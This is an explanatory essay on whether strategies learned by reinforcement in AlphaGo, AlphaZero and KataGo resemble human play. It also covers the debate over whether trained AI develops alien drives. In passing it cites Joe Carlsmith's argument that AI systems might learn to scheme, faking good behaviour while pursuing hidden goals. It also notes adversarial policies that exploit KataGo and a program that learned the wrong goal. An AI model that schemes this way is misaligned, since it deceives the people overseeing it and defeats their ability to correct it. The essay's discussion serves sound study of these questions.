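# Do strategies learned by reinforcement resemble human ones? The evidence from superhuman game-playing programs

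## How game-playing programs learn, and what it means to play like a human

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by making actions that led to reward more likely in future. In a board game, the reward can depend only on the final result, plus one for a win and minus one for a loss, regardless of how the program won or whether a person would have played the same moves. Programs trained largely or wholly this way, including AlphaGo and AlphaZero from the company DeepMind and the open-source KataGo, became stronger than any human at Go, and AlphaZero did the same at chess. These programs are a good test of whether training that rewards only success produces something that thinks like a human.

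Observers have described these programs as both alien and human. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, told a conference in December 2017 that AlphaZero plays "in a third, almost alien, way" (MIT Technology Review). Two months earlier, the computer scientist Nick Hynes had likened its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, to "an alien civilisation inventing its own mathematics" (repeated by the World Economic Forum, 2017). But the chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games, found a "very human sense of consistent purpose" in them. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) quotes Sadler alongside Garry Kasparov, who was pleased that the program had a dynamic style much like his own. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) says that the program accumulated thousands of years of human Go knowledge in a few days and also developed unconventional strategies. These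 remarks contradict each other less than they seem to, because "like a human" can mean several things.

The question matters outside board games too. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking in a personal capacity, examined an argument from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its first premise is that AI systems built with anything like current techniques will end up with a tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to earn reward in training. Carlsmith finds that plausible, though not certain, and disputes that doom follows from it. One reason to doubt the premise is that today's language models, unlike AlphaZero, which started with no human examples, absorb a huge amount of human writing before they are trained with rewards, so human-like representations are at least available to them.

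### Go for people who do not play it

Most of the evidence comes from Go. This summary of its rules follows the British Go Association's *How to Play*. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, which has 19 lines each way at full size. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. Each player tries to surround more of the board than the other.

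Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group; diagonals do not count. Strictly, this is a "string", and players also use "group" for several strings close together. The empty points next to a group along the lines are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

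An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. Suppose a black group encloses two separate empty points and White has already filled every liberty on the outside. To capture the group, White must fill both points. But the first white stone placed inside would have no liberties, and the rules forbid such a move unless it captures something. The black group is therefore permanently safe, and players call it alive. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Other groups are undecided, and live or die depending on who plays there first.

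A group's status as alive, dead or undecided is a forecast of whether it will survive. Human players end a game by both passing and then agreeing which stones are dead, and they play on if they disagree, but programs need a stricter method. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo as a sabbatical project, explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* that Go programs train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can score without anyone's judgement. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives much the same reason for using them in AlphaGo Zero. "Dead" is one of the first words a human learner hears, but AlphaGo Zero was not taught the concept and had to learn from wins and losses which stones could not be saved.

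In Go, when players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with up to nine extra stones, roughly one for each grade of difference. The number of these handicap stones is therefore also a measure of the gap between two players. In 2016 AlphaGo gave four handicap stones to each of three leading programs, Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi, and won 77%, 86% and 99% of the games, respectively. In chess, the two sides start with equal armies, each tries to trap the enemy king, and many games between strong players are drawn.

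### Two networks and a search

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. No computer can try every sequence of moves in either game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to reduce the search, which are to consider fewer moves at each turn and to look fewer moves ahead. Chess programs had long done this with rules of thumb and a scoring formula tuned by experts. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found rules of thumb that worked for Go, and the knowledge had to come from game records or from self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself.

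A policy network takes in the board as an image and gives a probability for every legal move, which narrows the choice of moves. A value network takes in the same kind of image and estimates who will win as a single number, so the search can stop before the game ends. AlphaGo had a separate network for each job, while AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and KataGo have one network with both outputs.

Tree search puts the two to work. Starting from the current position, the program builds a branching tree of possible continuations, and it grows the tree through many short trips, or visits. A single visit in AlphaGo Zero goes like this:

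1. From the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score (the formula is below), then does the same in the next position, and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. It adds that position to the tree. The policy network gives each legal move there a probability, which becomes the move's prior.
3. The value network estimates who is winning there.
4. The program works that estimate into the running average of every move along the path, and adds one to each move's visit count.

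At the third step, the 2016 version of AlphaGo also played a fast, rough game from the new position to the end and averaged the result with the value network's estimate. When the search ends, a program playing at full strength makes the move with the most visits, which usually also has a high average. The total number of visits in the search for each move measures how much a program looks ahead. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds.

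The score that steers each visit has two parts:

score = average value + c × prior × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

The second part is an exploration bonus, which is proportional to the policy network's prior for the move and shrinks as the search visits that move more often. The constant c sets how much the search explores. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, uses 1.1. Here is an invented position after 100 visits, with values from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The remaining 8% of the prior is spread thinly across moves the search has not tried.

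| Move | Average value | Prior | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.081 | 0.281 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 19 | 0.165 | 0.315 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.110 | 0.210 |

Move A has the best average, but B gets the next visit because it has had few visits relative to its prior. Suppose that visit reaches a new position that looks bad, at −0.45. B's average falls to 0.12 and its score to 0.278, so the following visit goes back to A, whose score is now 0.282. If the program had to move at this point, it would play A.

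The policy network gave move C a prior of only 2%, so the search has visited it just once. If that visit had returned 0.40 instead of 0.10, move C's score would be 0.51 and the search would visit it next. The network's priors strongly influence which moves the search examines at all, but good results can still outweigh them.

Silver and colleagues measured how much search adds to AlphaGo Zero's strength by rating the program with and without it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network alone, playing its most probable move, rated 3,055, while the full program rated 5,185. This gap matters when interpreting the evidence because a match shows how the network and search play together, while a study of the network's internals may leave the search out.

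Developers have called this kind of search human-like. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, examined 70 million. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described such selectiveness as arguably the more "human-like" approach. AlphaZero's search is human-like compared with Stockfish's, but it is still roughly a hundred times as large as a human's. DeepMind's comparison a year later put a grandmaster at hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero at tens of thousands and conventional engines at tens of millions.

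### Three training recipes

The networks begin as blank slates, or nearly so, and their habits depend on how people train them. Three recipes matter here.

| | Imitation, then self-play | Self-play from scratch | Text, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, KataGo | Language models |
| Starting point | Moves from human games | Random weights | Prediction of human-written text |
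| What improves the choice of action | The result of the whole game | The search's visit counts at every move | Typically a reward for the whole answer |
| Human examples | Millions of positions | None | Vast amounts of text |

AlphaGo's developers first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server to predict the move the human player chose. It predicted 57% of moves correctly on positions it had not seen. They then made a copy and trained it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, they adjusted the copy to make all the winner's moves slightly more likely and all the loser's moves slightly less likely, regardless of how good each move was. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network, which had learned only to imitate human players.

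The network trained to imitate human moves was the weaker player, but it worked better as the source of priors in the search, so AlphaGo used it there. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because humans pick a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. When the developers trained the value network on human games, it tended to memorise the results, so they trained it on 30 million positions from self-play, each from a different game. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 therefore searched first the moves a human would consider, and evaluated them largely by what had won in self-play.

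AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games altogether. Its training ran in a loop. The network started with random weights and played itself, with a search at every move. Training then adjusted the network to minimise

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights

where z is the actual result and v the network's estimate of it, p is the network's probability for each move, and π is the share of visits the search gave that move. The sum runs over all moves. In the invented position above, the network had proposed A with probability 0.60 and B with 0.30, while the search gave them 80 and 19 visits out of 100. Training would push the network towards 0.80 and 0.19. The improved network then guides a better search, which supplies better targets, and round it goes. To stop the loop from closing in on its own early habits, AlphaGo Zero replaced a quarter of the prior at the root of each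 search with random noise, so that any legal move had some chance of a look.

After three days and 4.9 million games of this training, the program beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days also beat AlphaGo Master, 89 games to 11. Master is an in-between case because it learned by the same loop but started from human games and kept some hand-made input features. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each game.

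A program that learns "from scratch" learns without human examples, but people still build some knowledge into it. AlphaGo Zero had the rules, a network shaped to fit the board's grid, and the knowledge that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry. KataGo also starts from random play, but it was given more knowledge of Go. Its inputs mark stones with one, two or three liberties, areas provably safe from capture, and stones that a standard chasing sequence called a ladder would catch. It also learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game. When Wu removed the hand-made inputs and two small endgame adjustments, a short training run took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. Because of these inputs, some of the Go concepts in KataGo's network are there because a person put them in, and anyone looking for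 concepts it discovered independently has to allow for that.

Language models start from the far richer human record of written text. Developers first train a network to predict that text, then apply reinforcement learning, often with a KL penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. According to the notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode, an answer may run to more than 100,000 tokens, or fragments of words, and simple reinforcement learning has to work out from the reward which of them led to success, whereas AlphaGo's search proposes a better action at every move.

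That contrast fits AlphaGo Zero, but the 2016 AlphaGo's policy network trained first on human games and then learned from a single result applied to every move in a game. In both respects it is closer to a language model than AlphaGo Zero is. Anyone who uses AlphaGo Zero's departures from human play to predict how language models will behave has to explain why those two differences should not matter.

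### Four ways to resemble a human player

The simplest way to compare a program with human players is to check whether it chooses the same moves in the same positions. The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the program's first choice is the move a human played. Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, found that chess engines, including an open-source version of AlphaZero, predict human moves poorly. Maia, an AlphaZero-type network trained on human games, did much better and could be tuned to players of a particular level. Five years later, *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still treated Maia as the standard to beat. A low score does not by itself show that a program plays unlike a human, because a world champion would also match a club player's moves poorly.

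A program can share human players' concepts without playing the same moves. The test is whether its network represents things players have words for, such as king safety. Doggers's *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* reports on a study by DeepMind researchers and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik that found strong evidence of such concepts in AlphaZero's network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. A program may also learn the same concepts in a different order from humans. Ladders are among the first things a human learns in Go, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

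Programs can also be compared with people by their mistakes, since two equally strong players can go wrong in quite different positions. If a program erred as humans do, its errors would occur mostly in positions that people also find hard. KataGo falls far short of this in some positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that were trained purely to exploit KataGo and beat it despite being far weaker at Go in general. Ordinary matches would hardly reveal these weaknesses because a program that wins nearly every game shows few of its errors, so researchers have to look for them.

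Conventions are arbitrary habits that work because everyone involved follows them, like driving on the left. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem where other solutions were possible. In a toy case from *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), two players each choose a lever and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Several levers give the same reward, so partners who train together can settle on any of these and do perfectly, but then fail with a stranger who settled on another.

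The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. Programs trained together may come to use the hint "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left", an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023). The code works for those programs, but a newcomer could not guess it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, designed a training method to discourage such private codes, and in preliminary tests it raised scores with human partners. Go and chess players have an opponent but no partner, so even a complete understanding of AlphaZero would not settle whether programs develop conventions like those of humans.

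Intelligibility, which is separate from all four, is whether people can understand and use a strategy once someone has shown it to them. A strategy no human would have found can still be intelligible. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol went against received wisdom, but players of every level, including Lee, have since studied it. AlphaZero's chess is a fuller example. The program gives up pieces early for much later gains, contrary to the usual habit of counting material, yet Sadler could explain in ordinary chess terms that it keeps its own pieces active and mobile and restricts the opponent's. Sadler and a co-author, Natasha Regan, had gone through thousands of games by then, and a beginner shown the same games would probably learn very little from them.

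## What theory predicts about strategies learned from reward

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the network scores well. The argument that this need not produce a human-like mind has three premises. Many different settings of the weights score well in training. Reward depends only on the score, so it favours none of those settings over the others. Few of those settings produce anything like a human mind. If all three premises are true, training will probably produce something unlike a human mind.

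Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the first two premises in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, an AI trained to paint a barn red may come to prefer smooth, regular arm movements, approving looks, bright colours or, most likely, a mixture of many such things. Each of these preferences leads to a red barn and so earns the same reward, and they produce different behaviour only when circumstances change. Their main real-world case is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to reproduce, yet most people weren't interested when sperm and egg banks made it possible to have hundreds of offspring. In Go, the corresponding claim is that many networks could choose winning moves in the positions that self-play produces and still differ wildly in positions it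 rarely produces.

The usual source for the third premise is Yudkowsky's (2008) essay *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. It pictures all possible minds as a sphere in which humanity is a tiny dot, and suggests that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. People use the essay to support a stronger claim than its stated conclusion, which is that nobody should generalise about all possible minds. If a mind's design takes up to a trillion bits to write down, a claim about all such minds has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false. This is a good reason to think that some possible AI is very unlike us, but not that training will find that one.

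The inference from "most possible minds are alien" to "the trained one will probably be alien" relies on a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Most of the dispute is about whether such a reason exists.

In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that animal minds came from a particular kind of optimisation, for survival in a dangerous and social world, and that the optimisation that produces AI is fundamentally different. This is a reason to expect strategies learned from reward to differ from human ones. By this reasoning, AlphaGo Zero should be an extreme case, because it was optimised only to win at Go.

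### Does training pick networks at random?

The best-known reply is Belrose and Pope (2024), *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were responding to Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI systems might learn to scheme, meaning to fake good behaviour in pursuit of hidden goals, but their reply applies to any argument of this form. They parody such reasoning with a counting argument that networks should memorise their training examples and fail at everything else, because a network that has learned those examples could do almost anything on new ones, and nearly all of the possibilities are wrong.

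One of Belrose and Pope's examples is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A network that gets all 992 right could in principle give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 problems. The share of these possible sets of answers in which even half are correct is too small for standard software to compute. Real networks trained this way do generalise to new problems, but it is also possible to build networks that don't. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and close to chance on new ones, and their weights were often close to those of networks that ordinary training finds.

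The parody shows that counting possible behaviours is the wrong method. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied by proposing to count weight settings instead, and the parody doesn't show whether that would work better. A toy network with two weights, each −1, 0 or 1, that multiplies its input by both can compute three functions: leave the input alone, flip its sign, or return zero. Counting functions gives each a one-in-three chance, but five of the nine weight settings return zero and two produce each of the others. In large networks, simple functions similarly tend to have far more weight settings than complicated ones, so a random draw from the settings that fit the data would usually give a simple function, which often generalises well.

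Experiments suggest that training behaves roughly like such a draw. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same examples and recorded how often each pattern of answers to new examples appeared. They compared these frequencies with estimates of how often each pattern would appear among random weights that fit the training examples. The two agreed closely across several kinds of network, and both strongly favoured simple patterns. The probabilities of different patterns varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

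Later work found that the match is less consistent. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved that, in simplified networks, guessing weights until some fit the training data generalises worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. Gradient descent, the standard method, instead repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces error. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared the two methods on small image classifiers with 30, 300 and 600 training images, and found that gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the number of images grew. All of this work concerns networks that learn from labelled examples or fixed targets. In reinforcement learning, the program's own behaviour determines what data it sees, so the results apply only loosely.

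Training strongly favours simple solutions, so the dispute becomes whether those solutions are also human-like. Neither the claim that most settings are alien nor the reply that training does not sample at random settles this. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, one commenter maintains that unwanted generalisations vastly outnumber wanted ones even after weighting by simplicity. Another answers that this argument would also rule out things deep learning does well, such as assistants that follow instructions in other languages after instruction training in English.

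The same discussion includes a case from reinforcement learning that supports both sides. Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right rather than to go for the coin, which makes it a small-scale version of Yudkowsky and Soares's barn painter. But moving the coin in a couple of percent of training games fixed the problem, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new data. What the program learned depended heavily on which situations training included, and the wrong rule it learned was simple and easy for people to understand.

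### Shared concepts from a shared world

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed a more positive reason to expect resemblance, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It starts from the observation that most of the detail in a system makes no difference to anything far away. For example, you can predict how a litre of gas pushes on a piston from little more than its temperature, pressure and volume, without tracking its molecules. The hypothesis is that the world is full of such compact summaries, that ordinary human concepts are mostly among them, and that a wide range of learning systems will converge on roughly the same ones because they contain the information worth keeping.

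In Go, liberties are an obvious candidate for a shared concept. Captures depend on liberties, so tracking them would help any program that has to foresee captures, however it was trained. Whether Go networks learned this concept is disputed. If the hypothesis is right, the third premise of the argument for alien minds is much weaker, because minds that predict the same world well would share many of their concepts, even if the space of possible minds is vast.

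The hypothesis applies only to concepts, not to goals, moves or mistakes. It also allows for natural concepts that people have never noticed, and these may be useful to a program that searches far more positions than any human.

### Opponents and partners

Game theory adds a reason for the moves themselves to converge, at least in some games. Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each position has a fixed value under perfect play, which you could in principle find by working backwards from finished games. Leaving draws aside, a position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if no move does. Nobody can carry out this calculation for full-size Go, but the value does not depend on who is playing or how they learned.

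A player who improves by any route therefore moves closer to the same standard. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites the general result that sound self-play methods converge to a minimax equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In a balanced game, a player using a minimax strategy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Minimax strategies are also interchangeable, so if two programs had each learned one separately, you could swap them in the middle of a tournament and neither would become exploitable.

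This pressure has limits. Several moves may preserve a win, and any win earns the same reward of plus one, so strong players converge on a set of good moves but can still differ in style within it. In a lost position, no move is better than another by this measure. The guarantee also applies to ideal self-play with enough computing power and memory, whereas a real network has practised on a tiny fraction of positions. Finally, programs converge towards good play, which resembles human play only as far as humans play well, so a move no human would make may be a better one.

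Games with partners work differently. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow human drivers' conventions even if self-play has taught it another solution. Suppose two cars arrive together from different roads, one on the other's right. They could follow the rule "the car on the right goes first" or the rule "the car on the left goes first". The reward is 1 if exactly one car goes and 0 if both go or both wait:

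| | Second car: right first | Second car: left first |
|---|---|---|
| First car: right first | 1 | 0 |
| First car: left first | 0 | 1 |

Unlike minimax strategies, the two rules are not interchangeable. As in the lever game, a program trained with copies of itself could settle on either one and then fail with drivers who use the other. More training would not favor switching, because the program already scores 1 every time.

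When players can cooperate in more complex ways, far more conventions can work. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that programs trained from scratch in a cooperative game with an open communication channel would almost certainly not learn to speak English, even with unlimited computing power. They tested a remedy in Diplomacy, a strategy game where players have to cooperate as well as compete.

Language models face both kinds of problem. A proof's validity does not depend on its reader's habits, so rewarding valid proofs pushes every capable system towards arguments that work. The notation, the order of the steps and the level of detail are largely conventions. A reward based only on the result does not favour the human conventions, so any tendency to keep them has to come from the model's starting point.

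### How far reward moves a model from its starting point

A KL penalty makes that pull precise. Write π_ref(a) for the probability that the reference policy gives to an action a, π(a) for the probability under the new policy, and r(a) for the reward. An action can be a single move or a whole written answer. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

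The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate, and β sets the price of separating. Bakhtin and colleagues use the same objective, with a policy that imitates human players as the reference. The best possible policy has a simple form:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β) ÷ Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Rewriting the rewards with this formula turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the new policy π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

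Reward multiplies the reference policy's probabilities. Belrose and Pope describe this as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. An action that has zero probability under the reference policy therefore keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

Take an unusual action to which the reference policy gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, and suppose that all the alternatives earn the same, lower reward. For the unusual action to reach even odds, exp(advantage/β) has to equal 9,999, which means an advantage of about 9.2β. Every further tenfold drop in the starting probability adds 2.3β to the bill. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and only the unusual action gives the correct answer, the result depends on β like this:

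| β | Advantage | Odds multiply by | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1β | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 5β | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 10β | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 20β | 485 million | 99.998% |

A moderate penalty can therefore keep a model close to human text even when stranger output would earn more reward, while a weak one hardly restrains it. The model is most likely to stop resembling humans where strange behaviour earns a large, reliable advantage. When actions earn equal reward, the formula preserves the reference policy's preferences between them, including its preference for human conventions.

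Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a model needs human-like machinery to produce human-like output. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar as an individual. Predicting them well would not make her drunk, and being drunk would make her worse at it. They argue that people can predict each other by using their own brains as a model, but a language model starts with nothing like a human brain. This is a fair objection to inferring a model's feelings or motives from its text. It is a weaker objection to the claim that models and humans share concepts, since the actress does need to understand what the drunks are talking about.

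### What sampling misses and search can find

The formula describes where training would end up if it found the best policy. In practice, a model usually learns from answers it has produced, so it cannot learn from a success that never occurs. If it tries a problem 64 times, an action with a 1 in 10,000 chance on each try appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴, or about 0.6%. The model would need about 6,900 tries for an even chance of producing that action. So even with no KL penalty, reinforcement learning tends to build on what the starting model already does fairly often.

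Training can sometimes get past that limit. A long run may make millions of attempts, so a trick that is useful on many problems has many chances to turn up. Training can also learn a rare action in stages. Suppose the action consists of two unusual steps, each with a probability of 1%. If the first step is useful by itself, training may raise its probability to 50%. The full combination then has a probability of 0.5% per try, and about a 27% chance of appearing at least once in 64 tries.

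Tree search gives a program another way to reach unlikely moves, because the exploration bonus directs visits to neglected moves without relying on the policy to sample them by chance. But a very low prior can still prevent the search from trying a move. With KataGo's constant of 1.1, an untried move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of only 0.004 after 1,600 visits. If the move needed a bonus of 0.1 to overtake the leading move, the search would take more than 800,000 visits to try it.

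In AlphaGo Zero's training, the random noise added at the root of the search closes much of this gap. If a tenth of the noise falls on our move, its prior rises to about 0.025, and after 100 visits its bonus is already 0.28. The search will probably visit the move, and if it turns out well, the extra visits will raise its prior in the next round of training.

Jacob and colleagues explain that this kind of search maximises value while staying near a prior policy, with the constant c setting how near. AlphaGo Zero can move far from its starting point because the prior changes with each round of training. Suppose, as a simplification, that every round applied the KL formula to the previous round's policy, and that our 1-in-10,000 move had an advantage of one β. After ten rounds its odds would have multiplied by 22,026, making it the most likely move. With a fixed reference policy, its probability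 would stay at 0.03%.

This method is hard to apply to language models. Eric Jang explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the exploration bonus relies on counting repeat visits, but a language model almost never produces the same continuation twice. A half-finished argument is also harder for a program to judge than a Go position halfway through a game. Jang does not rule out that some form of forward search will work for language models.

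### Predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and the replies to it lead to predictions when applied to trained programs. Most of these predictions are compatible with each other, since they concern different kinds of resemblance. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, nevertheless objects that they present no theory that data could falsify.

| Idea | Prediction | What would count against it |
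|---|---|---|
| Many weight settings score equally well | Programs trained from scratch behave in non-human ways in positions that training rarely reached | Their mistakes fall where human mistakes do |
| Natural abstractions | Networks that never saw a human game contain human concepts, in a form that also works in unfamiliar positions | The concepts are missing, or fail outside familiar positions |
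| Fixed values in zero-sum games | Programs with and without human training data come to prefer the same moves as they get stronger, and sound human theory reappears | Equally strong programs keep disagreeing about which moves win |
| Many workable conventions | Programs trained from scratch cooperate well with their own copies and badly with people | They cooperate equally well with people they have never met |
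| KL penalty and sampling limit | Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a language model already did, and departs further when the penalty is weak and training is long | Short training with a strong penalty produces behaviour that the starting model almost never showed |

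## Watching the matches: AlphaGo's and AlphaZero's unusual play

People judged these programs by watching them play long before anyone ran a controlled comparison. Their reputation for alien play rests largely on one move. AlphaGo played it in Seoul on 10 March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

### Move 37

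AlphaGo was playing Black. Lee had just put a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, and AlphaGo replied diagonally next to it on the fifth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the other stone towards the edge. The opponent usually gets some territory along the side, while the attacker gets influence, meaning strength in the open part of the board that may help later.

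Shoulder hits are common, but players normally aim them at stones on the third line. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, repeat a saying that the fourth line gives influence, the third gives territory and the second only defeat. Players were conventionally taught that a shoulder hit on the fifth line is too generous, because it lets the opponent take territory one line higher than usual.

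Michael Redmond, the professional commentating in English, thought move 37 was a transmission error, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*. "I don't really know if it's a good or bad move," he told viewers, as quoted in the Daily Herald's *What AlphaGo's sly move says about machine creativity*. His fellow commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, points out that AlphaGo had been breaking conventions since move 13, when it left out an extension that professionals always made, and that move 37 helped those earlier unusual moves work together.

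After the match, Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Google Arts & Culture attributes the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations, so it presumably came from the policy network trained to predict human moves. That network learned from games played online by strong amateurs, who may not play like professionals such as Lee.

A 1-in-10,000 move is also less rare than it sounds. If 100 of the legal moves in every position each had that probability, a player would have a 1% chance of choosing one of them each turn. Over 75 moves, the player would choose at least one in about half of all games. Most of those moves would be bad, so Move 37 was unusual in being both unlikely and good.

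People disagree about how good move 37 was. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive because a hundred or so moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. In the analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a much stronger program than the AlphaGo of 2016, would have made one exchange first and then played the same move. But KataGo's main developer adds that the program's estimate of who is winning barely changes around move 37, that Black had other moves about as good, and that Lee's reply was fine. KataGo's analysis is the better guide here because Hassabis's argument depends on how the game happened to continue.

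### How the search could choose it

The version of AlphaGo that played move 37 had first learned to imitate human games, so the move is not evidence about training from scratch, although people often cite it as an example of what reinforcement learning discovers when it is free of human influence. In the design that Silver and colleagues published shortly before the Seoul match, the network that imitated humans also supplied the priors for the search. If it still did so during the match, AlphaGo's training on human games made move 37 harder to find.

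The search formula shows how a program can still get there. The number of visits it takes before the search tries a neglected move grows with the square of the bonus the move needs, so a small gap is far easier to close. These are the figures for a prior of 1 in 10,000 and KataGo's constant of 1.1:

| Bonus needed to overtake the leading move | Visits before the search tries the move |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 826,000 |
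| 0.02 | about 33,000 |
| 0.01 | about 8,300 |

AlphaGo played move 37 in a position where several moves were about equally good, and an unlikely move has the best chance of being searched in such positions. Once the search has tried such a move, good results can outweigh its tiny prior probability, and the value network's estimate doesn't depend on how likely a human is to play it.

The version that played Lee was newer than the published one, so its numbers may have been different. Even so, a program can start from human play and still choose a move to which its own model of human play assigns a very low probability, because it uses something other than that model to evaluate the results. This matters for language models, which also start by imitating people but usually lack this kind of search.

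Unlike AlphaGo, KataGo never imitated human players, so it can show how a program trained from scratch evaluates move 37. According to its developer, a recent KataGo network gives the move a prior probability of about 25% before any search, which makes it a natural candidate. That is much higher than the human-trained network's estimate, though the comparison covers only one position.

### Lee's move 78

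Lee had lost the first three games. He played White in the fourth, on 13 March, and by the middle of the game commentators were giving up on his position. With move 78 he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre. Gu Li, another top professional, had not expected it and called it a divine move. Google's estimate of the chance that a human would play it was again 1 in 10,000.

Move 37 looked inhuman because a model of typical players assigned it a low probability, but the model assigned the same probability to a move that a human had played. A low probability in this model means that a move is rare among typical players, and the best humans make such moves too.

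*AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports that AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move. At that point the program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. Its estimate collapsed only at move 87. AlphaGo then played a run of very bad moves, up to move 101, and resigned after move 180.

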